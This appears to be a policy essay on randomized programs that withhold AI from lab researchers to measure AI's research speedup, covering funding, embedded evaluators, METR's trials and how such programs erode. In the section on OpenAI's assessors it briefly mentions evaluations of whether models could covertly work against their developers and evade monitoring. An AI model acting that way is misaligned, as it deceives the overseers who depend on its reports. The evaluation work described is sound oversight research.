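A lab can also hand parts of the program to an outside operator, which requires no agreement with a rival. The outsider can pay for the program, assign the work and run the experiment, or hold the data and publish the results. The lab can hand over any one of these and keep the rest.

Outside money covers bonuses and administration, but it does little to reduce the loss of research time, which a lab's leaders worry about most in a close race.

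If an outsider runs the experiment, managers can no longer influence the lottery. The lottery also continues by default until the lab cancels the contract, so nobody inside has to defend the program in every budget round. But the lab's researchers still have to do the withheld tasks by hand, and an outsider can't order them to. The lab can also restrict what the outsider sees.

Having an outsider hold the data stops a lab from hiding an awkward result. Suppose the lab's software sends task times to the outsider every week, and the outsider publishes the speedup on dates fixed in advance. The lab can't change earlier results, and if it ends the series, everyone will see when. The contract should list the figures that the lab may never redact: the speedup, its margin of error, and the numbers of tasks drawn, finished and exempted. Anthropic removed from the October assessment most of the evidence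 that METR found most informative, so an operator would be unwise to leave the redaction terms unsettled.

### What a subsidy would cost

The table shows the estimated quarterly cost of a program in the example lab. The estimates assume that six people run the program at a cost of $400,000 per person a year, that a researcher's time is worth $4,000 a day, and that only a fifth of researchers register tasks each week in the smaller program.

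| Item | 1% withheld | 5% withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses of $150 for each withheld hour | $0.8 million | $3.9 million |
| Team to run the lottery and analyse the data | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Researchers' time spent registering tasks | $0.2 million | $1.1 million |
| Audit and software | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| **Pay and administration** | $1.7 million | $5.7 million |
| Research lost at a speedup of 1.5 | $0.9 million | $4.3 million |
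| **Total** | $2.6 million | $10.0 million |

Pay and administration come to just under $7 million a year for the smaller program and about $23 million for the larger one.

An hourly bonus rewards people for working slowly. A researcher who stretches a 12-hour task to 14 hours earns another $300 and raises the measured speedup from 1.5 to 1.75. The funder could instead pay a fixed $1,800 for the task, based on an estimate made before the draw. The total would be the same, but researchers would then gain by rushing. Someone who doesn't know which tasks were withheld should therefore check the quality of the work.

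The last item before the total is the hardest to compensate. At $4,000 a day, $4.3 million pays for the 17 researchers whose output the lab loses in the 5% program. But a frontier lab can already afford 17 more researchers, and would probably have hired them if it could find good ones.

More computing power could make up for the lost labour, but at a much higher price. Under Redwood Research's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, a lab that loses 1.7% of its labour needs about 2% more compute to keep its pace. For a lab that spends $10 billion a year on research compute, that would add $200 million a year, nearly nine times the cost of pay and administration. The extra chips might also arrive months after the lab has lost the time.

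Losing a lead can cost a lab far more than any of these figures. Suppose winning the race is worth $100 billion more to a lab than coming second. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a two-day delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by 1 percentage point if the labs could be up to 200 days apart, and by 9.5 points if they could be up to 20 days apart. The expected loss is then $1 billion or $9.5 billion. At a speedup of 1.8, the 1% program delays the lab by only 0.4 days a quarter, but the expected loss would still be $200 million or $2 billion.

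These losses are real only if the race has a finish line and ends soon. If it has no finish line, the figures in the table are more accurate. But a funder has to persuade the lab's leaders, and leaders who believe in a finish line will not accept a few million dollars in exchange for a lower chance of reaching it first.

A subsidy can still change a lab's decision when the race is less close. In the earlier two-lab example, running a program left a lab worse off by half a day's research each quarter. A calendar day of research by the lab's 1,000 people is worth about $2.9 million. If the funder also covered pay and administration, an extra $1.4 million a quarter would make the program worthwhile.

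Whatever the amount, the funder should pay for each withheld task only after an auditor has confirmed it. A grant paid in advance gives the lab no reason to continue the program once it has the money.

### Who could pay

Philanthropy has enough money for the 1% program. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. At one lab, a 1% program would cost about a tenth of that sum each year, and a 5% program about a third. Donors might reasonably question whether a charity should pay bonuses to some of the best-paid employees in the world.

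Donors who fund AI safety work often do so because they expect AI to speed up its own development, so a sceptic could discount a high speedup estimate from a program they pay for. The operator can remove much of this doubt by publishing the lottery rules and the analysis plan before any data arrive. Donors also change their priorities, so a standing program would need money committed for several years.

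A government could easily pay for the program, and METR's post on the biology trial suggests that AI safety institutes could run trials. The drawback for a lab is that a government paying for the measurement could also use it to regulate the lab. A government that opposes regulation might prefer a low result or no result, and could cut the budget after an election. Statistical offices protect unemployment figures from similar pressure by fixing publication dates in advance, and the same rule would work here.

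Having the lab pay the operator directly is the quickest arrangement but the least independent. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. An operator that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient about exemptions, even if it never falsifies data.

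A levy on labs would give each lab less power over the operator and could reward labs for continuing. Suppose three labs each pay $10 million a year into a fund, which returns the money in proportion to the withheld hours they deliver. If all three withhold the same number of hours, each gets its $10 million back. If one stops, it gets nothing back and the other two get $15 million each. The lost $10 million is close to the full yearly cost of the 1% program, so a lab would save almost nothing by quitting.

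Handing the program to an outside operator only works if a law or a long contract keeps the labs paying the levy. The labs would also share an interest in a cheap, undemanding operator, so a board that none of them appoints should choose the operator and set its budget for several years at a time.

### The biology trial of 2025

Outsiders have run a large trial that randomly withheld AI from people, though not from an AI lab's staff. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus. They randomly gave 77 of 153 novices access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

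AI made no significant difference to the main result. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. But those with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, thanks three funders: the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum is an organization of AI companies, and it helped pay for a test of AI companies' models. Hong and colleagues say that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication. Giving funders that role is defensible for a study that might teach people to make viruses. Publishing a speedup poses no comparable danger, so a withholding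 program's funders should have no say in whether the operator publishes it.

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $84 for each hour participants spent in the laboratory, according to METR's post, whose author helped run it. Pay and administration for the 1% program would cost more, about $325 per withheld hour, mostly because researchers at a frontier lab cost more than students. The post says that money is a smaller barrier than finding talent, especially people who can run operations well. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

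The trial's timing illustrates why a single study quickly becomes outdated. The sessions ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Four new frontier models launched during the trial, and participants received two of them partway through, so the result reflects a changing mixture of models. According to the post, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks.

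The post proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. It doesn't ask companies to delay their releases. A footnote describes a possible "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting people as new models appear, which would be the outside equivalent of a standing program. Most costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap once the participants are there.

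The trial also had too few successes to settle its main question. The planners had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A withholding program is less prone to this problem because it measures how long tasks take, so almost every finished task provides information.

A lab could copy several of the trial's precautions. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using public random numbers, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The organizers supplied restricted laptops and blocked AI tools, email and messaging. Only four of the 76 participants assigned to work without AI admitted to using it occasionally. A frontier lab could block AI tools on the withheld tasks, but its researchers can't work without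 email.

One finding suggests that resentment could grow over time. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced. Researchers assigned to work without AI might likewise come to overestimate how much it would help them.

The trial is a good precedent for outside funding, administration and custody. But no AI company lost research time to it, so it provides little evidence about whether a lab would accept that loss.

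### What practitioners report

The interview study by Paskov and colleagues, led by researchers at the think tank RAND, gives a broader picture of such trials. They approached 53 experts in the summer of 2025, and 16 took part. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, despite several attempts to include more. The interviews also took place a year before labs began embedding evaluators, so they are a better guide to running trials from outside a lab than to working inside one.

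Proprietary or security concerns made three of the 16 studies that the experts discussed unlikely to be published. One expert said that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues add that researchers who depend on a developer may not be able to negotiate such a contract. An operator should therefore agree on publication rights with the lab before accepting its money or data.

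Outsiders also struggle to find the right participants. A researcher studying AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A trial of AI research would face the same choice, since most people who do frontier research work at the labs.

Models can change without notice. A cybersecurity researcher found that the same model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an outsider measured a fall in the speedup, a new safety filter might be the cause, and an operator inside the lab could check whether it was.

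Two of the remedies suit outside operators particularly well. Several organizations could build a shared library of test tasks, for which one expert saw "huge economies of scale". Operators could also offer an amnesty after a study, so that participants can admit they used AI and analysts can exclude their data. Researchers would probably trust this promise more from an outsider with no say in their promotion.

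Paskov and colleagues conclude that public and philanthropic funders are uniquely placed to support studies that no single organization has an incentive to pay for. This lack of incentive is the free-rider problem from the two-lab example. Funding a shared task library would solve part of it without slowing any lab down.

### Embedded evaluators so far

An evaluator who already works inside a lab could run the lottery there. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By early December, Anthropic had fulfilled much more of this promise than OpenAI.

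On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access to its internal systems. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

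Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. The highest tier, which only METR has reached, adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

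These terms came after hard bargaining. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR's measurement of Anthropic's acceleration was a separate project that began before the September commitment, as McCandlish explained in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still falls short because it has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. He compares METR with accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

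The social ties matter less for a withholding program than for a general risk assessment, because the result depends less on the evaluator's judgment. The draw uses a public random number, and anyone can recalculate the speedup from the task times. But the lab's ability to withdraw access matters just as much in both cases, because a lab that can remove the evaluator can stop the program. A contract requiring two quarters' notice would at least produce two more results after the lab decided to quit.

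OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring.
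- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments covers how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research.

The access is also narrower than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that Apollo's six researchers will work at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but says it doesn't meet the pledge. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data just because it is unfavourable.

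Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

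Under these rules, an operator could not run a reliable withholding program. The operator needs to ask randomly chosen researchers whether they worked without AI, and it can't do that if the company chooses whom it may speak to. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told the operator that a whole team was ignoring the lottery, the operator would need the company's confirmation or independent evidence before it could publish that.

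Employees may also be afraid to speak to outsiders. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report, says that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, a contract for a withholding program should state that any researcher may discuss their assigned tasks with the operator.

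Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what a program needs. Because METR isn't allowed to see model architecture, it couldn't read the records of some withheld tasks, but it could still randomly select which tasks to withhold and record how long they took. Neither company appears to have asked its evaluators to run a randomized comparison.

### Experiments outside the lab

Outsiders can avoid taking research time from the lab by experimenting on people other than its researchers. They could recruit outside researchers who do similar work, write fixed tasks that resemble lab research, or hire contractors to redo tasks that the lab has already finished.

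| Design | Research time the lab loses | What carries over to the lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator runs the lottery | Up to the withheld share | The speedup on real tasks, with private code and compute | The lab can end it |
| Trial on outside researchers | None | Whether AI helps, and roughly how much it helps with coding | Other people, code and models |
| Fixed tasks modelled on lab research | Almost none | The gain from one model to the next | Tasks become outdated or leak |
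| Past lab tasks redone by contractors | A few hours to prepare each task | The speedup on self-contained tasks | Contractors don't know the code |

An outside trial may cost as much as a program inside the lab. Lab researchers do thousands of tasks with AI anyway, so the operator pays extra only for the withheld ones. Whoever funds an outside trial has to pay for both groups. Matching the precision of the 1% program, which produces about 430 withheld tasks a quarter, would take about 860 tasks in each group. If the tasks take 12 hours without AI and 8 with it, participants would work about 17,200 hours. At $150 an hour, paying them would cost $2.6 million a quarter, the same as the total for the 1% program including the lost research.

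No lab can cancel a trial on outside researchers, such as METR's first trial with open-source developers. But outsiders can usually test only released models, while the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were internal. Outsiders also have much less computing power, so they plan smaller experiments and may spend more of their time on work where AI helps a lot or work where it helps little. The measured speedup could therefore be higher or lower than a frontier lab's.

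Giving everyone the same fixed tasks makes models easier to compare, because differences in difficulty no longer blur the result. If this halved the spread in task times, the trial would need only a fourth as many tasks, and pay would fall to about $0.65 million per quarter. METR's pilot used this design with a single fine-tuning task and measured a speedup of 1.8 between two Anthropic models. However, people who repeat a task will remember it, and a future model may have been trained on the solution. A task library would therefore need new tasks every quarter, with some old ones kept so that results can be compared across quarters.

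Fixed tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. They come with a goal and a measure of success, whereas a lab researcher often has to work out which question is worth asking. AI may help less with that, so the speedup on fixed tasks may be larger than the speedup on research as a whole.

Contractors could redo tasks the lab has already finished, which would bring their work closer to what the lab really does. The lab would supply each task with the code as it stood before the task began, and a lottery would decide whether the contractor redid it with or without AI. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026) reports that OpenAI did something related, asking contractors to upload real work from current or earlier jobs to test how well its AI handles such tasks.

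Using contractors distorts the measured speedup mainly because they don't know the lab's code. Suppose a task takes a lab researcher 12 hours without AI and 8 with it, a speedup of 1.5, and a contractor first needs 10 hours to understand the code. If AI doesn't help with that, the contractor takes 22 hours without AI and 18 with it, and the measured speedup is only 1.2. If AI cuts the 10 hours to 4, the contractor takes 22 hours without AI and 12 with it, and the measured speedup is 1.8. The operator could reduce the error by separately timing how long contractors spend learning the code, or by hiring the lab's former employees.

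The lab would also have to show contractors its private code. Tasks from a year ago are less sensitive, but they may no longer resemble current work, and the lab may have trained its newest model on the solutions. Contractors couldn't repeat a task that needed a large training run, because nobody would pay for the compute twice. This design suits debugging, data processing and analysis much better than the experiments that use most of a lab's compute.

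An operator could use an outside series of fixed tasks to fill the gaps between measurements inside the lab. Suppose that in one quarter the lottery inside the lab gives a speedup of 1.5 and the fixed tasks give 1.8. If the fixed tasks give 2.4 a year later and the ratio between the two speedups has not changed, the speedup inside the lab is about 2. The operator could check the ratio by running a new lottery each year.

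The lab would then have to withhold AI in only one quarter out of every four. At a withheld share of 5% and a speedup of 1.5, it would lose 1.5 days of research a year instead of 6. If the lab later refused to repeat the lottery, the operator could continue the outside series with released models. The operator's estimates for the lab would become less reliable each year, but forecasters would still see whether each new model helped people more than the last.

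## Spotting and preventing erosion of the program

A withholding program can keep drawing tasks by lottery and reporting a speedup from AI every quarter while that estimate loses its meaning. This happens if researchers and managers keep the work that AI helps most out of the lottery. METR ran into this problem with open-source developers, even though they were not racing anyone.

### METR's two trials

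The first trial ran from February to June 2025. Becker and colleagues paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to do real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks in advance, split up those that would take more than two hours, and guessed how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They finished 246 tasks and took 19% longer on those where they could use AI.

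The developers mostly kept to the rules. In 54 screen recordings of tasks without AI, the researchers found three cases of AI use, at least one of which looked accidental. Developers failed to finish seven tasks in the group without AI and six in the group with it. They dropped another 24 on purpose, most often because a task turned out to be too hard, and the researchers found no sign that the coin flip was the reason. After the trial ended, however, one developer said they were unlikely to join another because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

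METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |
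| Same result as a speedup (s) | 0.84 | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| Interval for s | 0.72 to 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.61 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both later intervals include zero effect, and METR judged the data an unreliable measure of AI's effect on developers, mainly because 30% to 50% of developers had held back tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, so the trial never recorded those tenfold speedups. Other developers refused to take part.

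METR blames the developers' higher expectations of AI more than the pay cut. It thinks the estimates are probably too low. It also believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

The second trial had more tasks and more developers than the first, but it was not more trustworthy. It lost its value mostly before tasks were randomly assigned, when developers held some back. Screen recordings can't help at that stage. The design let developers choose what to submit, so holding back a task was not cheating.

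In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing work mattered. AI cut task times by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. For the developer who gained most, the cut was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. Under these assumptions, the overall cut would be about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup.

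TFD warns that this can't truly correct for data nobody collected, and it uses assumptions that lean towards a high speedup. The 20% figure could still be too low, because the tasks developers avoided may have been unlike any they submitted, and going from 20 hours to two cuts the time by 90%.

### What METR has tried since

METR listed six possible remedies: shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay; data on how people already use AI; questionnaires; fixed tasks; tests of what AI agents can do alone; and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. By late November 2026 it had published work on four of them, none of which required anyone to go without AI altogether.

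METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It estimated that AI sped up the tasks in the transcripts by a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR calls this a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people don't necessarily create ten times as much value when the tasks they give to AI go ten times as fast.

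Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed a wider group of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate for the gain in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, possibly because they knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

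METR's pilot used the fixed-task remedy on a single fine-tuning task, but it compared a new model with an older one. On testing AI agents, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

METR does not appear to have tried the other two remedies. Its *Notes* and *Updates*, which list its shorter publications up to November, include no new trial in which developers work without AI. The survey asked people what they would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of that month's salary. It does suggest a small trial that would repeat the question and then actually take the tools away from some respondents, which would give them a reason to answer carefully.

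A lab has two advantages over METR. It can make the withheld tasks part of the job, whereas METR's developers could leave. It can also see the work that researchers don't register, while METR had no complete record of what else its developers were working on.

### How a program erodes inside a lab

Lab managers and researchers both have reasons to avoid the lottery, and a close race gives them more. The table lists the main ways they can weaken a program and a sign of each.

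| What happens | Effect on the measured speedup | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Managers exempt urgent work | Too low, if AI helps most with that work | Researchers had forecast larger savings from AI on the exempted tasks than on the rest |
| Researchers secretly use AI | Too low | AI accounts are active during withheld hours, or code appears in large blocks |
| Researchers register only tasks they don't mind doing by hand | Too low | Registered tasks account for a falling share of AI spending |
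| Researchers leave withheld tasks unfinished | Too low, if these are the long ones | The completion rate is lower for withheld tasks |
| The withheld share shrinks | Less precise | Withheld hours fall relative to research hours on the payroll |
| Leaders "temporarily" suspend the program before a launch | Missing for those weeks | Gaps line up with launches, and restart dates slip |
| Tools come with AI that nobody can switch off | Too low | Withheld tasks take less time than similar tasks on a computer with no AI at all |

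Selective registration is the hardest to spot, and standard checks on trials may miss it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) assessed randomized studies with a checklist from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. For an ordinary trial, the checklist covers random assignment, whether people stuck to their assignment, missing outcomes, measurement and selective reporting. A program could do well on all five while researchers kept the tasks that AI helps most out of the random draw.

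The lab therefore has to compare registered tasks with everything else its researchers do. If registered tasks take up 90% of working hours but only 60% of AI spending, the lab is spending six times as much on AI per hour of unregistered work, which suggests that the lottery is missing the work that matters most.

Unfinished tasks are easier to detect, at least in a large program. The first METR trial had too few, seven against six, to show much. The example lab, with 1,000 researchers and a withheld share of 5%, would draw about 2,170 tasks a quarter for withholding. If the lab normally finished 97% of tasks, a drop of even one percentage point among the withheld tasks would be hard to attribute to chance.

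Secret use may be more common than the first METR trial suggests. In the online experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 31% of the participants assigned to work without AI left the page during the task. The software saved their answers every minute, which captured direct evidence of AI use, such as pieces of a chatbot conversation, in 6% of the group. In another 7%, the text suddenly grew in a way that suggested pasting. Both checks would have missed someone who retyped the AI's answer.

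The resulting error grows as AI improves. If researchers secretly used AI on 13% of the withheld tasks, a lab would measure a true speedup of 1.5 as 1.44 and a true speedup of 4 as 3.6. Researchers would also have more reason to cheat as AI improved, because working without it would slow them down more.

The withheld share can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. If the program covers 50 researchers' worth of work and the lab grows from 1,000 researchers to 1,500, the share falls from 5% to 3.3%. A manager can also relabel work as something other than research, so the lab should count the hours of everyone in a research job, however their work is labeled.

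A suspension leaves the most visible gap in the data, but leaders can easily excuse it. A lab that launches a model every quarter and suspends the program for four weeks each time loses 16 weeks of data a year. Those weeks are also unusual because people work under pressure and may rely more on AI, so data from the other 36 weeks can't replace what was lost.

Some ordinary tools contain AI, so people may use it even on tasks where it is supposed to be withheld. The first METR trial banned AI autocomplete on those tasks but allowed search engines, some of which use AI in the background. If such tools cut a 12-hour task to 11 hours, the measured speedup falls from 1.5 to about 1.4. Researchers who lose practice at working by hand take longer on withheld tasks, which raises the measured speedup, and the two effects could cancel out without anyone noticing. Having a few people do comparable tasks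 on a computer with no AI would at least isolate the effect of the tools.

Most of these problems make AI look less useful than it is. When a lab's models and AI spending are growing fast but its measured speedup is flat, erosion is one of the first explanations to check. Leaders can also use a low measured speedup as an excuse to end the program, arguing that AI isn't making much difference.

### How far off the result can be

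Suppose every task takes 8 hours with AI. Four fifths of the tasks take 12 hours by hand, a speedup of 1.5, and one fifth take 32 hours, a speedup of 4. The average time by hand is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 32 = 16 hours, so the true average speedup is 16/8 = 2.0. If researchers withdraw all the 32-hour tasks, the lab measures only the 12-hour tasks and reports a speedup of 12/8 = 1.5.

| Share of the 32-hour tasks withdrawn | Average time by hand | Reported speedup |
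|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 hours | 2.0 |
| A quarter | 15.2 hours | 1.9 |
| Half | 14.2 hours | 1.8 |
| All | 12.0 hours | 1.5 |

When researchers withdraw the tasks that AI speeds up most, the resulting error is worse for a standing program than for a single study, because it can hide the trend. Suppose that over three years, as models improve, the share of tasks with a speedup of 4 rises from 10% to 20% and then to 40%, while the rest stay at 1.5. The true average rises from 1.75 to 2.0 and then 2.5. If researchers withdraw the tasks with a speedup of 4 every year, the lab reports 1.5 each time, and forecasters conclude that nothing has changed.

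More careful analysis helps only a little. Trial researchers often analyse people as assigned, as the online experiment did, keeping everyone in their randomly assigned group whatever they did afterwards. If managers exempt the 32-hour tasks after the draw and researchers finish them with AI in 8 hours, this method counts those 8 hours as withheld work. The average for withheld tasks falls to 11.2 hours and the estimated speedup to 1.4.

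That is even further from 2.0, but it stops the lab from choosing which tasks to leave out. The lab can then correct for the fifth of tasks that researchers did not do by hand. The average saving of 3.2 hours over all drawn tasks becomes 4 hours when divided by the 80% share done by hand, which gives 12/8 = 1.5 again. The lab can't recover 2.0 from these times alone, because nobody did the 32-hour tasks by hand.

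Forecasts can correct more of the error if some of the tasks that AI helps most remain. Suppose researchers guess each task's time with and without AI before the draw, as METR's developers did, and their guesses correctly identify the fifth of tasks that AI helps most. If managers exempt half of that fifth, the lab can count each remaining task in it twice, which restores the average of 16 hours and the speedup of 2.0. This assumes that the exempted tasks resemble the ones that stayed.

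Real forecasts are less accurate. In the first METR trial, developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest (the correlation between their estimates and actual times was about 0.6), but they were wrong about whether AI would help. TFD found larger savings where developers had forecast them, but it tried different cut-offs and chose one that gave a larger difference. A lab should set its cut-off before it looks at any results.

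### Rules for exemptions

The lab should write its exemption rules before the first draw, when no manager knows whose work the lottery will pick. "Urgent" is a poor criterion, because in a close race nearly everything is urgent. A workable set of rules might be:

- A task qualifies if it responds to a security incident, or if a scheduled training run would otherwise wait more than a day for it.
- Someone outside the team that asked decides within a few hours.
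- The task stays in the records, with its forecasts and the time it took with AI.
- The lottery draws another task of the same type from the same team, so that an exemption moves the burden without removing it.
- Managers can exempt at most 5% of all drawn tasks, and at most half of any one type.

The 5% cap matches the one in the legal duty proposed earlier. In the example above, it would keep the reported speedup at about 1.9 or higher. The limit for each type keeps some tasks of that type in the data, so the lab can still reweight them.

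A time limit would give people less reason to ask. The lab could let researchers switch to AI after 20 hours by hand, and record only that the task would have taken longer. The developer who feared spending 20 hours on a two-hour task would know the worst case in advance. In the example, this limit makes the average recorded time 13.6 hours, so the lab could report a speedup of at least 1.7. This is less precise than a full measurement, but much better than losing those tasks and reporting 1.5.

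### Usage logs

The lab needs records that show whether people follow the exemption rules. Software can log when researchers use AI and block the lab's own AI tools during a withheld task. A few randomly chosen screen recordings would also help, although people have to watch them. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of recordings, less than a third of the time the developers in their study worked.

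The logs should also cover tasks done with AI, because people who run several agents at once struggle to time each task. Suppose a researcher uses three agents to do three tasks that would each take 12 hours without AI, and spends 4 hours on each. If the researcher instead records the 8 hours each task was open, the lab reports a speedup of 12/8 = 1.5 when the true speedup is 12/4 = 3. In the first trial, screen recordings and developers' own reports gave nearly the same result, so this problem seems to have grown with the use of agents.

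Researchers may resent the logs, especially if managers can use them to judge performance. The lab should give access only to the people who run the program. The amnesty suggested for outside operators would work for researchers too.

### Publishing the share actually withheld

A lab that announces a 5% program should publish the share of all paid research hours that its researchers actually worked without AI. It should also report the share of AI spending that went to work outside the draw, to accompany the task counts that a regulator or outside operator would publish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that study reports often omit how researchers monitored compliance and where they departed from their original plans.

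With these figures, readers can make their own corrections. If a lab reports a speedup of 1.5 and says that a fifth of tasks are missing, a reader who thinks the missing tasks had a speedup of 4 can calculate an average of 2.0, and one who thinks it was 10 can calculate 3.2. If the lab didn't report the missing share, both readers would have to accept 1.5 or ignore it.

Some work will be too sensitive to describe. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A lab could similarly list each category of work it left out of the draw and that category's share of research hours and AI spending, without describing the work. An auditor, whether voluntary or required by law, could check the totals.

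### Outside sign-off for suspensions

An exemption affects one task, but a suspension removes all the data for as long as it lasts. Suspending the program should therefore require the agreement of someone outside the lab, such as an embedded evaluator. Every suspension should have a restart date, and the lab should have to ask again if it wants an extension. In a real emergency, such as an ongoing cyberattack, leaders could suspend the program for three days on their own authority.

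The outsider can begin with how much time a suspension would save. A four-week suspension of a 5% program saves at most 1.4 days of research, and only about half a day at a speedup of 1.5. If leaders say a launch depends on the suspension, they are probably thinking of a few particular tasks, which the exemption rules already cover. Leaders could also cut the share to 1% for a few weeks, which would save most of that time and keep the series going.

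Rivals could take a published suspension as a sign that a launch is near, so the outsider could delay the notice until after the launch, but for no more than 60 days, and then publish the dates and the reason. The contract has to guarantee the outsider's right to publish them, because otherwise the lab could end the program by suspending it repeatedly.

### When to shrink, redesign or end the program

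The lab should also decide in advance what would justify changing the program. The thresholds in this table are judgement calls, and another lab might reasonably choose different ones.

| Change | Condition | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the share from 5% to 1% | The quarterly margin of error has stayed within 5% for a year, or the lab is in a close race | Announce it, and go no lower than 1% |
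| Redesign | For two quarters, more than 15% of drawn tasks were exempt, unfinished or done with AI, or registered tasks covered less than 80% of AI spending | Run the old and new designs side by side for a quarter |
| End | A cheaper measure has stayed within 10% of the lottery's result for two years, or people do less than a tenth of the research themselves | Get outside agreement and publish the final data |

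The condition about a close race is deliberately easy to meet, because leaders who have a legitimate way to reduce the program are less likely to undermine it in secret.

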